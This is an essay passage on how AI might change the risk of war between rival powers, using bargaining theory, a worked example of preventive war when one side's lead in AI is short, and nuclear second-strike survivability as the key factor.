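A new feature of the rivalry affects the risk of war only if it changes a state's reasons to fight. *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, by Coe and Dalton, provides a test for this. In the standard theory, arming makes a state bolder and its rival more cautious, and the two effects cancel out. Arming makes war more likely only if it causes a shift in power that a weakening state wants to prevent, leaves the two sides unsure who is stronger, or makes peace so expensive that fighting looks like a way to end the expense.

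AI takes up a small share of military budgets, so the expense of keeping the peace gives little cause for concern. Uncertainty is more worrying because states can misjudge a rival's software for a long time. AI's effect on shifts in power is harder to judge, because its rapid spread keeps a follower from falling far behind but also means that the leader will soon lose its advantage.

The earlier example of preventive war shows why a short lead can be dangerous. Suppose the leader in AI would win a war now with probability 0.7, but only 0.5 once its rival has caught up next year. The prize is worth 10, and fighting reduces the leader's payoff by 1. Fighting now is worth 6, while waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the leader attacks. It might not attack if the war would take longer to win than the lead would last, because its chance of winning would then not really be 0.7. The prospect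 of nuclear retaliation would also make waiting the better choice, as in the earlier example.

Most of what is new therefore matters much less than whether each side can still be sure of retaliating after an attack. If AI let one side track the other's submarines and mobile missiles, the present rivalry would start to look more like the Anglo-German rivalry before 1914, when Fisher could propose sinking a fleet in port. If AI did not make such tracking possible, faster models and private laboratories would probably affect how a crisis unfolds more than whether either government chose to start a war.

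Changes in nuclear forces would be an early sign. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards launching on warning. The theory predicts such a change from a state that fears for its missiles, but American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons are enough to explain it without AI. A change that only makes sense as a response to AI would be stronger evidence. For example, China might start keeping its mobile missiles hidden in tunnels in peacetime after learning that American software could track them on the road.
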